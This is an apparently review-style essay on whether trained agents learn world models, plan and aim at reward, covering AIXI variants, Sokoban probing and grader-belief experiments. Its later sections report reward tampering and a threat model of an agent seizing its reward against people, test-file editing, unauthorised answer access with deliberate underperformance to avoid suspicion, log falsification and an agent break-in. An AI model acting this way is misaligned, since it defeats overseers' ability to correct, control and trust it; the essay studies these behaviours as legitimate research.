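The best possible agent switches between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7. It would switch there only if the lever's chance of paying were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the researcher knows the probability to within a tenth. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the switch comes at *r* = 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. The researcher recovers a complete world model by repeating this for every state, action and possible result.

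An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability is *P*, then

*error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

For the lever, this gives the following limits:

| | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Failure rate 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.020 |

Depth can therefore make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds even a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, it must have learned the lever's probability to within 0.02.

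The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action breaks the machine one time in a thousand, the limit on the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability of a break. An agent could therefore meet the standard and still act as if the machine never broke.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They made the agents more competent by training them on longer records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in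 a very small environment.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step. An agent choosing between two levers for a single pull needs to know which is more likely to give a reward, but not how likely either is to do so. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive a useful bound on those probabilities from such an agent's choices.

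The theorem also doesn't cover agents with one fixed goal, such as most of the model-free agents in games. In the door example from the discussion of value equivalence, when the red and blue rooms are both worth 10, an agent can value the door correctly without knowing how often it leads to each room. But an agent that sometimes has to reach the red room and sometimes the blue one needs to know this. In the theorem, the variety of goals forces the agent to learn the probabilities, much as a larger set of value functions forces a value-equivalent model to become accurate.

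The proof requires unusual goals. An agent that can choose correctly between "at most 7 payouts" and "more than 7 payouts" is already very close to answering questions about probabilities, so it is less surprising that a researcher can extract probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of these goals, but nobody has shown that a researcher could do the same with an agent that is competent only at ordinary tasks, such as fixing software or booking flights.

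Language-model agents follow a wide variety of instructions, which makes them better candidates for the theorem than a program that only plays chess. But the theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, and language-model agents see only part of theirs. Also, nobody has measured whether a single failure rate holds across all their goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Someone could in principle recover the same probabilities from a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history, even though an agent using the table would calculate nothing when it acts. Richens and colleagues state this limit themselves.

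### Self-AIXI: predicting its own actions

An ideal agent can do without AIXI's search through possible plans. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that replaces this search by predicting its own next action.

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a second mixture, of policies that might describe its own behaviour. It updates the weights of both by Bayes' rule as it acts. The value it gives to an action *a* is

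*Σ(π) Σ(ν) ω(π) × w(ν) × Q(π, ν, a)*

where w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, ω(π) is the current weight of policy π, and Q(π, ν, a) is the expected return from taking *a* in ν and then following π. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. This action is at least as good, by its own estimates, as what it predicted it would do. The choice then becomes new data about its own behaviour, so it comes to predict the better action, and its estimates of earlier actions improve as a result.

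The earlier card game shows how Self-AIXI works and where it can fail. In that game, three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Suppose Self-AIXI knows these rules but initially predicts that it will choose at random in later rounds. An opening diamond then seems to win only a quarter of the time, so it opens with a heart. AIXI would open with a diamond, because it would search ahead and find the three diamonds.

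If Self-AIXI always opens with a heart in a card game, it may never learn what it would do after opening with a diamond. Catt and colleagues' proof that it converges to AIXI therefore relies on an assumption called "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's estimates must not be much worse after the actions it avoids than after the actions it takes. They conjecture, but don't prove, that this holds except in some exotic cases. They also assume that the set of policies includes Self-AIXI's own.

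Kim and Lee remove the first assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. In the card game, it would sometimes open with a diamond by chance. It would then choose two more diamonds, because a heart at either point would certainly lose. After enough of these games, it would correctly predict the two later diamonds and deliberately open with a diamond. Kim and Lee prove that this version eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible, and that the margin depends on how often it acts at random.

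In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. The result supports the idea that learning can replace much of the search. It is little evidence on whether an agent can do without a world model, because Self-AIXI uses its mixture of environments for every estimate.

### AIQI: predicting only returns

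Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, uses a mixture of return-predictors instead of a mixture of environments, and it never predicts observations. Each predictor takes the history and a possible action and gives a probability for each level of return. AIQI averages these predictions with Bayesian weights and picks the action with the highest expected return, except for a small fraction of the time, when it picks an action at random.

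Returns arrive late. If a return covers four steps, the agent can't compute the return from step 10 until it receives the reward at step 13. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history only at regular intervals, far enough apart that each return is complete before AIQI has to predict the next. It keeps a separate predictor for each possible starting point of the interval, so one is always ready.

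Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is "strong asymptotically ε-optimal". With probability 1, its expected return eventually comes within ε of the best return still available, and stays there. To guarantee a margin of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, and with returns on a scale from 0 to 1, their theorem allows the following settings:

- AIQI acts at random on one step in 1,000.
- It divides returns into 1,000 levels.
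- Each return covers 66 steps.
- It inserts a return every 104 steps.

The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include a correct one. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds because the return from an action depends on what AIQI does afterwards, so the correct hypothesis must also predict AIQI's own behaviour.

In one respect this guarantee is stronger than any AIXI has. AIXI can stop exploring too early, and no deterministic agent can achieve this kind of optimality for small margins across all environments. But the guarantee only compares AIQI with the best performance still available after its past actions. If AIQI erases the only copy of a database, the theorem compares its later performance with the best anyone could do without the database. If a fatal action is always available, an agent that keeps acting at random will eventually take it. So AIQI can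 satisfy the theorem and still perform terribly in an environment with traps.

AIQI and AIXI also differ when they learn from someone else's records. Suppose both see records of many card games in which the players choose at random. A heart is the better opening for such players, so AIQI opens with a heart. AIXI learns the rules from the same records, works out that it can choose three diamonds, and opens with a diamond. Kim and Lee use a game of almost the same form to prove that AIQI can stay well short of the best policy however many records it sees, while AIXI would learn to play well from them. Once AIQI learns from its own games, the main guarantee applies again.

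Kim and Lee also built a working version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict returns. It earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same amount of computing time on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Most of this advantage came from skipping the tree search. They shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's runs to keep the test manageable, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computation.

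In the dispute about current systems, AIQI weakens the objection that model-free agents can't approximate AIXI, because it can approach AIXI's performance without modelling its environment explicitly. But this also means we can't conclude that an agent predicts what its actions will do just because its performance approaches AIXI's.

This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents, because the two theorems concern different abilities. AIQI maximises one fixed reward, while the agents in their theorem have to handle new goals on request. AIQI could value the door to the red and blue rooms perfectly without having learned which room is more likely. If its reward then came only from the red room, it would have to learn new values from experience. Although AIQI has no explicit world model, it might contain an implicit one, because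 some of its return-predictors might calculate the return by simulating the environment.

Neither theorem shows that standard model-free training works this well. AIQI averages over a vast set of hypotheses, while an ordinary policy-gradient method adjusts one network. Researchers have to examine such a network to find out what it has learned.

### A model-free agent that plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can trap a box against a wall and make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Its network has a memory laid out like the grid and updates this memory three times before each move.

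Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for two predictions about each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be that this will never happen.

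To find these predictions, the researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the network stores for one square. The probes predicted the agent's future moves much better than similar probes that were given only the board, so they were probably not solving the puzzle themselves.

When the researchers drew the decoded predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its internal plan matched its later actions better.

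A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels where the agent would normally take a short route instead of a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed.

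| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same change with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same change with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans affect the agent's behaviour. The timing during training also supports this, since the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

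The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one. The plans are also narrower than a full world model, which would predict the result of any action, including ones the agent would never take. They predict only what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. In that respect the agent is more like Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour, than like AIXI.

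Sokoban also suits this network unusually well, because the network's memory has one place for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in the original kind playing a small version of Pac-Man. They cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their result shows that model-free training can produce planning, but not how often it does.

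### Good predictions without the mechanics

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe a network that predicted extremely well but seemed to lack the right world model. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It read the coordinates of a sun and its planets and predicted where they would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

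Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m₁m₂ / r²*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned this law, a little extra training should have enabled it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

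They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one sample of systems, the best formula was

*force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))*

Four other samples each gave a different formula, all equally meaningless. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer had to guess a quantity that the comparison model received as input. But that disadvantage doesn't explain why three of the five formulas ignore distance, which the transformer could calculate from the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaved as if it applied different rules to different samples.

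Their general method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalizes from a small amount of new data. In the board game Othello, different move orders can lead to the same board. The researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network on a few examples, and tested it on other games. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for different boards. They also tested a simpler task in which a marker moves along a line of five positions. A score of 1 is perfect.

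| Network and task | Same answer for the same situation | Different answers for different situations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five positions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, five positions | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no earlier training, Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On Othello, learning to predict moves didn't help the transformer on this test, although about 90% or more of the trained networks' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board usually allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that learning to predict moves didn't help because the network learned only as much about the board as that task required.

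This resembles value equivalence. It also fits the theorem about goals, since these networks had only one task. The orbit experiment is therefore a reason not to infer a world model from good predictions, but it doesn't show that an agent with many goals would also fail to learn one. Networks with more suitable designs can do better at physics. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that had his laws of motion built in.

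### Telling a world model from a set of rules

An agent with a usable world model uses a single representation of the situation for every task. An agent with separate rules for each task can give the same answers on familiar tasks, but its rules may be inconsistent with each other. For example, an Othello player's rule for finding legal moves could imply a different board from its rule for counting pieces. Changing the task reveals the difference between the two agents, because task-specific rules often can't be reused the way a world model can.

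The best test is therefore to change the goal but keep the environment the same. For example, an agent could learn to reach the red room in a building, and then be told to reach the blue room, which it has passed many times without reward. An agent with a usable world model should do well on its first attempt, while one with only stored values or task-specific rules would need more experience.

Richens and colleagues' procedure could make this test more precise. A researcher could use the agent's choices between many pairs of goals to estimate how often a door leads to the blue room. If the agent has one world model, these estimates should roughly agree, even if the model is wrong. If the estimate is 0.7 for one family of goals and 0.3 for another, the agent is probably using separate rules, as the transformer seemed to do with its five laws of gravity.

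A large enough set of rules could pass any finite test, so the test goals have to be ones that training didn't cover. This is difficult with language models, because their training data cover so much. An invented environment with unfamiliar rules would be a better test than chess or a copy of a popular website.

Passing would show that the agent has a usable model, but not that it plans with it. To show that, researchers would have to change the agent's prediction of an action's outcome, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban routes, and see whether its choice changes to match.

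The evidence on whether language models contain a world model is mixed. Vafa and colleagues cite Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can infer a hidden fact from scattered pieces of training data and apply it to new tasks, as a world model would allow. They also cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that language models make inconsistent predictions about a molecule when its written representation changes, which is the same failure as giving two answers for one Othello board.

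Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether trained agents plan with a world model. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* rejected a change to a mail server after correctly predicting that the change would fail. But most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did worse on average with an exact simulator than without one.

The intervention is easier with written reasoning than it was in Sokoban, because the prediction is in plain words. A researcher could replace "this change will fail" with "this change will work" and let the model continue. If the model then made the change, the prediction was guiding its choice. If it did the same thing whatever the text predicted, the written plan was not controlling the action. The network might still be planning internally, but only probes like those Bush and colleagues used could find that.

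## Do trained agents aim at reward?

AIXI compares its plans by the total reward it expects from each. In a trained network, by contrast, reward is a number that the training program used to adjust the weights. The network may have come to aim at reward, at the task that earned it, or at something that merely accompanied the task in training. All three aims produce the same behaviour as long as doing the task well is what earns the reward.

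### What reward does in a policy-gradient update

The office robot from earlier gets a reward of 1 for a day's cleaning and could get 10 by typing on the keypad. This version doesn't plan, and its policy has one weight, θ. Each day it goes to the keypad with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise it cleans. At the start, *p* is 1 in 100,000.

On an ordinary day the robot cleans and earns 1, which is almost exactly its average reward. The advantage is practically zero, so the weight barely changes. Over 1,000 days, the robot has about a 1% chance of ever trying the keypad. In the other 99% of cases, the available reward of 10 has no effect on training.

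If the robot does press the keypad, the advantage is 10 − 1 = 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy-gradient update is

*new θ = θ + 0.1 × 9 × (1 − p) ≈ θ + 0.9*

This multiplies the odds of pressing by e^0.9, or about 2.5, so *p* rises to 2.5 in 100,000. A dozen presses would raise *p* above one in five, and the robot would have formed a habit of pressing the keypad without ever comparing 10 with 1.

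The earlier planning robot, by contrast, went to the keypad before it had ever received the 10.

### The case that an advanced planner would seize its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They found that such an agent can never distinguish a message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to signal that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

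Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box removes the problem of judging the world correctly, but the agent still has two hypotheses about its reward:

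- The box hypothesis: reward equals the number on the box, and so tracks the state of the world.
- The camera hypothesis: reward equals the number the camera sees, and so tracks the signal.

The box hypothesis and the camera hypothesis both fit everything the agent sees in normal operation, like the robot's two hypotheses about the keypad. The agent can tell them apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The software passes on whatever number is in the camera's view, so the reward is 1 and the agent abandons the box hypothesis.

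Cohen gives six assumptions that lead from this ambiguity to disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks many valuable tasks require this, just as a player in an unfamiliar video game has to work out what scores points.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information when the information is worth the price. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.
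3. The agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. A chess program probably would, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a theory that includes a planet and a computer that judges the game. An agent that already has to understand computers and cameras needs little extra complexity to represent the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap compared with the reward at stake. This fails if the agent counts only its next few rewards.
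5. The agent's possible actions include some way of taking control of its reward, even against human resistance.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents at a game whenever winning is possible.

An agent that satisfies all six would take control of the camera, keep it pointed at a 1, and guard it indefinitely. Cohen's example is an agent that could cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. The agent would build more defences against people or comets even for that gain, because nothing else counts in its calculation. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as a competition for energy that would leave people none for growing food.

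Developers could try to teach the agent that its goal is not what the camera sees by covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. But the camera hypothesis would still fit the data if amended to say that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks tricks like this might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to test this.

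The agent might also bypass the camera and rewrite the program that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses this incentive and compares it with experiments in which scientists put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Cohen replies that the agent would still need to secure the computer, because people could notice and shut the agent down.

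The argument is persuasive for agents that satisfy its assumptions. AIXI satisfies the first two by construction, and the fourth if its remaining life is long enough. An agent trained by policy gradient might satisfy none of them. The robot with one weight, for example, has no hypotheses about its reward.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that trained agents will probably not care about reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

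Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has strengthened its trash-collecting, not an interest in the button. The robot might even avoid the button, since it can predict that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor.

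A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness in the same way and produced people who mostly care about other things.

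Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The robot with one weight, for example, would have to press the keypad several times before the guarantee applied.

The objection doesn't cover accidents. An agent could press the button by chance early in training and form a habit of pressing it, as the robot with one weight could. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effect of pressing it. That may be practical for a physical button, but it is harder with a coding agent, which often works on the same computer as the tests that determine its reward.

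Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and seize its reward. He denies that this matters in practice, because as far as he knows AIXI is not the limiting form of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. AIXI Labs makes the opposite claim about long-horizon agents that keep learning.

### Agents that plan over predicted reward

In the interview, Cohen describes an agent that gets far more reward than any person could and asks, "is that really going to happen without trying?" An agent that faces a series of new video games can't know in advance what each one requires. It has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation.

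This reply works well for an agent that discovers its goals from a score. It is weaker for language-model agents, which usually get their goals from written instructions. Their reward normally goes to the training program and does not appear in their context.

Another reply is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* credits the writer gwern with this argument. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

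That limit matters for the comparison with AIXI. If MuZero's model predicted that pressing the keypad gives a reward of 10, its search would favour pressing it even if the agent had never done so. In this respect, an agent that plans using predicted reward resembles AIXI much more closely than a policy-gradient agent does. DreamerV3 falls in between because it acts without searching but could learn to press the keypad entirely from trajectories generated by its model.

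Even these planners aim at predicted reward, which may differ from the actual reward signal. PETS uses a reward formula supplied by its designers, and a formula that scores only a robot's speed gives no points for tampering with anything. MuZero has to learn to predict reward, and if it has only been rewarded for cleaning, its network may predict no reward for using the keypad. AIXI would give some weight both to the hypothesis that its past rewards came from cleaning and to the hypothesis that they came from the keypad, while a single network may represent only one of these.

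Language-model agents are a harder case than the agents either side had in mind in 2022. Developers train them by policy gradient, but only after pretraining them on text that discusses reward. Turner now concedes on his website, TurnTrout, that he overlooked this. He had assumed that an agent would form its goals before it had any concept of reward. A pretrained model may already produce thoughts about reward, and further training can strengthen them. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

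### Habits that reward left behind

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a classic case of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right.

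This is clear evidence of a learned habit. An agent that aimed at reward and had any understanding of where it came from would have gone for the coin. But the CoinRun agent was a small network with no concept of reward, so the result is weak evidence about an agent whose training data includes textbooks on reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* provides a more relevant test. Turner writes on TurnTrout that the researchers gradually nudged the language model Claude towards modifying its own reward function, and that Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. Turner counts this as support for his view, and it is evidence against a strong drive to seize the reward signal. But the test covers only tampering, and a model could leave its reward function alone while still choosing every action for the reward it expected.

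### Reward hacking and reasoning about graders

Turner points out that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer, for example by writing the expected test results into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Almost all the reward hacking researchers have observed is specification gaming. This doesn't show that the models aim at reward, because the behaviour could equally come from a habit of making tests pass.

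Højmark and colleagues cite some recent cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Anthropic found that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This behaviour is too flexible to be a simple reflex, but the model might have wanted a good score, to avoid getting caught, or one as a means to the other. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

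Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's late-2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, as evidence that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unintended behaviour is acceptable, partly prevents this. Pure reward-seeking doesn't easily explain the misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, because it need not earn any reward. Training seems more likely to have changed the model's general tendencies, though some models may also have come to treat the grader's approval as a goal.

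A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Researchers can count how often a model writes about its grader before acting. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. During one part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and ability. In one scenario it rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

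Later alignment training had uneven effects:

- In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In a test where scoring well would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

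The first result could mean that the model became honest or that it stopped writing about the grader, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. The rates are also much lower in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, which is narrower than reasoning about a grader.

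None of these counts can establish that a model has reward as its goal. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that an action will get higher reward. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of OpenAI's post, also disputes the post's interpretation of the transcripts. More metagaming also didn't reliably change o3's behavior. In one scenario about hiding power-seeking answers from a safety board, reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started.

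### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided relying on what models write. They reasoned that if a model aims at its grader's approval, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour.

To teach the model what the grader prefers, the researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers couldn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because models recognised this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the contrast between grader and user and sided with the user.

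A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might also infer that users like it, and adopt it to please them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers style *f* and the users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

*gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate of f when the users prefer it)*

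where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four copies of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other three changed little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

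They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2 in log-odds. A fixed habit of completing tasks can't explain the late checkpoint's behaviour, because changing its beliefs about the grader was enough to make it usually keep its promise. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

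The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On a choice between two ways of building a list in code, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The fake documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

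This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can turn a grader's approval into something like a goal. It comes from a single training run of an older model, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results. They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please different targets: the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but it often failed on the model trained to please users.

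Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from a newer network, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Like the altered routes in Sokoban, this suggests that the network uses the representation and doesn't merely contain it.

Neither result shows that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. The two would behave alike under supervision, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader once the grader could no longer affect anything else the model cared about.

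The promise test doesn't meet Turner's standard for proving him wrong either. His standard requires a model that, after ordinary training, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and also tries to influence the reward signal. The late checkpoint's 87% is above that threshold, but in those cases the model broke its promise in order to complete the task. It came closer to the standard when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, because it then usually gave up the task, but it didn't interfere with the grader.

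AIXI would also consider what happens after the current task, as the planning robot did when it gave up a day's cleaning to try the keypad. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks, which give a model no opportunity to sacrifice the current task for a later gain.

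## Where AIXI itself falls short as an ideal

A system that behaves differently from AIXI isn't necessarily worse, because AIXI itself has defects. A bad choice of universal machine can stop it from ever exploring, and adding exploration can lead it into irreversible mistakes. Its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI. It also needs unlimited computation, so it offers little guidance to an agent that has to decide what to ignore. In 2025, a defender of AIXI replied to most of these criticisms, though the replies vary in quality.

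### The choice of reference machine

A predictor that switches to another universal machine makes only a limited number of extra errors, because each new observation can correct its beliefs. An agent has less protection, because its beliefs also determine which observations it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs priors under which AIXI never gets the observations it needs to correct its beliefs.

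The dogmatic prior can be built for any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever". It gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that if the agent ever departs from that policy, it goes to hell, where the reward is 0 forever. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as AIXI's usual mixture. The hell hypothesis gets a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture gets ε/2, where ε is a small number.

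Suppose ε is 0.01, the left lever pays 30% of the time and the right lever pays 90% of the time. Once the agent knows how often the left lever pays, it expects these average rewards per pull:

- Left: 0.30, because the hell hypothesis and the usual mixture agree about this lever.
- Right: at most about 0.01, because the hell hypothesis has 99% of the total weight and predicts no reward.

The agent pulls the left lever. The result has the same probability under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence for or against hell, and the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million pulls. The agent can try the right lever only if its expected reward from the left one falls to 0.01 or less.

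Leike and Hutter apply the same idea to an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. An agent that counts only its next reward avoids this, because disobeying the policy when it is about to guess wrong can't lower that reward.

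Under the indifference prior, AIXI's choices are arbitrary. Each program on the machine that defines this prior starts with a string of bits that can reverse the agent's actions, so that "left" has the effect of "right". For every program that leaves an action unchanged, another program of the same length reverses it. If the string is as long as the agent's finite life, left and right therefore have equal value at every step. Leike also constructs a Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl from taking any action.

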